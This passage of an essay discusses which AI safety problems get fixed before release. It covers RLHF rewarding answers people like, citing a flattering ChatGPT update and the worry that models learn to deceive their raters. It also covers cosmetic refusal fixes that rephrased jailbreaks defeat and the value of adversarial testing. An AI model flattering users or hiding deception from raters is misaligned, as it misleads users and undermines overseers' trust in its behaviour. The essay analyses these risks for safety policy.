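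The first commenter on Dai's essay, apparently the researcher John Wentworth, worried less about shortening the time available than about solutions to legible problems that make illegible ones worse. His main example was RLHF, which rewards a model for answers people like and so can teach it to please them instead of being right. In a mild case, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings helped produce OpenAI's flattering ChatGPT update. If learning to please people makes deception harder to detect in a more capable model, RLHF did harm even if it never changed a release date.

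Christiano wrote that alignment research should address real alignment problems, and he warned against vaguely equating progress on RLHF with progress on alignment. The strongest case against RLHF concerns its use in making chatbots inoffensive and popular, and it applies much less to using human ratings to study how a model deceives its raters.

### Making dangers embarrassing

If companies delay release only until embarrassing problems are solved, someone who wants them to wait for a solution to a dangerous problem could try to make that problem embarrassing. In the example, the company at first waits only for the embarrassing problem to be solved, and releases the model at month 12. If a public demonstration makes the dangerous problem equally embarrassing, the company waits until month 18. The public is then never exposed to the dangerous problem, and its exposure to the illegible one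 falls from 18 months to 12. Four months of research on the dangerous problem would have reduced the public's exposure by less, though the delay hurts the company and its customers.

Dai's proposal to make problems legible may therefore be incomplete. A teacher of students heading for media careers wrote in the thread that Microsoft's Bing image generator had for years produced advertisements for menthol cigarettes aimed at toddlers whenever the class asked for them, and had only recently begun to refuse. Microsoft surely didn't need to be told what was wrong with such pictures, but few people outside the classroom would have seen them. By contrast, after the security researcher Kevin Beaumont publicised a weakness in Recall in 2024, Microsoft postponed the product within weeks.

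Public pressure of this kind works best on dangers that a journalist can see and describe. An agent that breaks into a company makes a good story, and developers have had reason to fear it since July 2026. A model's ability to help with a biological weapon is harder to demonstrate responsibly, because a convincing public demonstration might also teach an attacker something. Independent testers can report the result without publishing the instructions, but readers then have to trust the testers. There is almost nothing to demonstrate for Dai's more philosophical problems.

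Dai suggests a way round this last difficulty in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, crediting the idea to a discussion with another commenter. Leaders could be persuaded that important problems probably exist which neither they nor their advisers can see, even without understanding any of those problems. They would then know that solving every problem on their list isn't enough to make a release safe. But admitting that unknown problems may exist is unlikely to embarrass anyone, and it gives a company no test to pass, so executives could agree and still release the model.

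Campaigners also risk losing credibility, as OpenAI did over GPT-2. If they make a minor flaw sound catastrophic, they may delay one release but make a later, better-founded warning easier to ignore.

Embarrassment also fades as people get used to a fault, as they did with chatbots' invented facts, even though a false medical answer was no less dangerous in 2023 than in 2022. A company that delays a release only because of bad press may stop waiting when the coverage fades. Campaigners would therefore do better to use a scandal to obtain a lasting rule, such as a published threshold.

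### Cosmetic fixes

A company can also stop the embarrassment without removing the danger. If reporters show that a chatbot gives weapons advice, its developer can train it to refuse the reporters' questions. The bad publicity stops, but an attacker who rephrases the questions still gets help.

A campaign that makes solving the dangerous problem a condition of release can leave the public worse off if the company responds with a superficial fix. In the example, suppose that at month 13 the company trains the model to refuse obvious requests, concludes that it has solved the problem, and releases the model. Researchers would have solved the problem five months later, but if managers move them to other work and the solution slips to month 24, the public is exposed to the danger for 11 months. Without the campaign, the exposure would have been 6 months.

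Campaigners can reduce this risk by demanding that a fix survive an attempt to defeat it. OpenAI ran tests of this kind on gpt-oss, and the British government's AI Security Institute ran them on ChatGPT agent. Counting how often a model refuses requests reveals much less about whether a fix works.

Dai's objection also doesn't apply to research of this kind, even though the problem it studies is highly legible. One commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* cited jailbreak research. If attacks keep succeeding and defences keep failing, the results support more cautious policy. In the example, a researcher who shows at month 13 that the company's fix doesn't work could move the release back to month 18.
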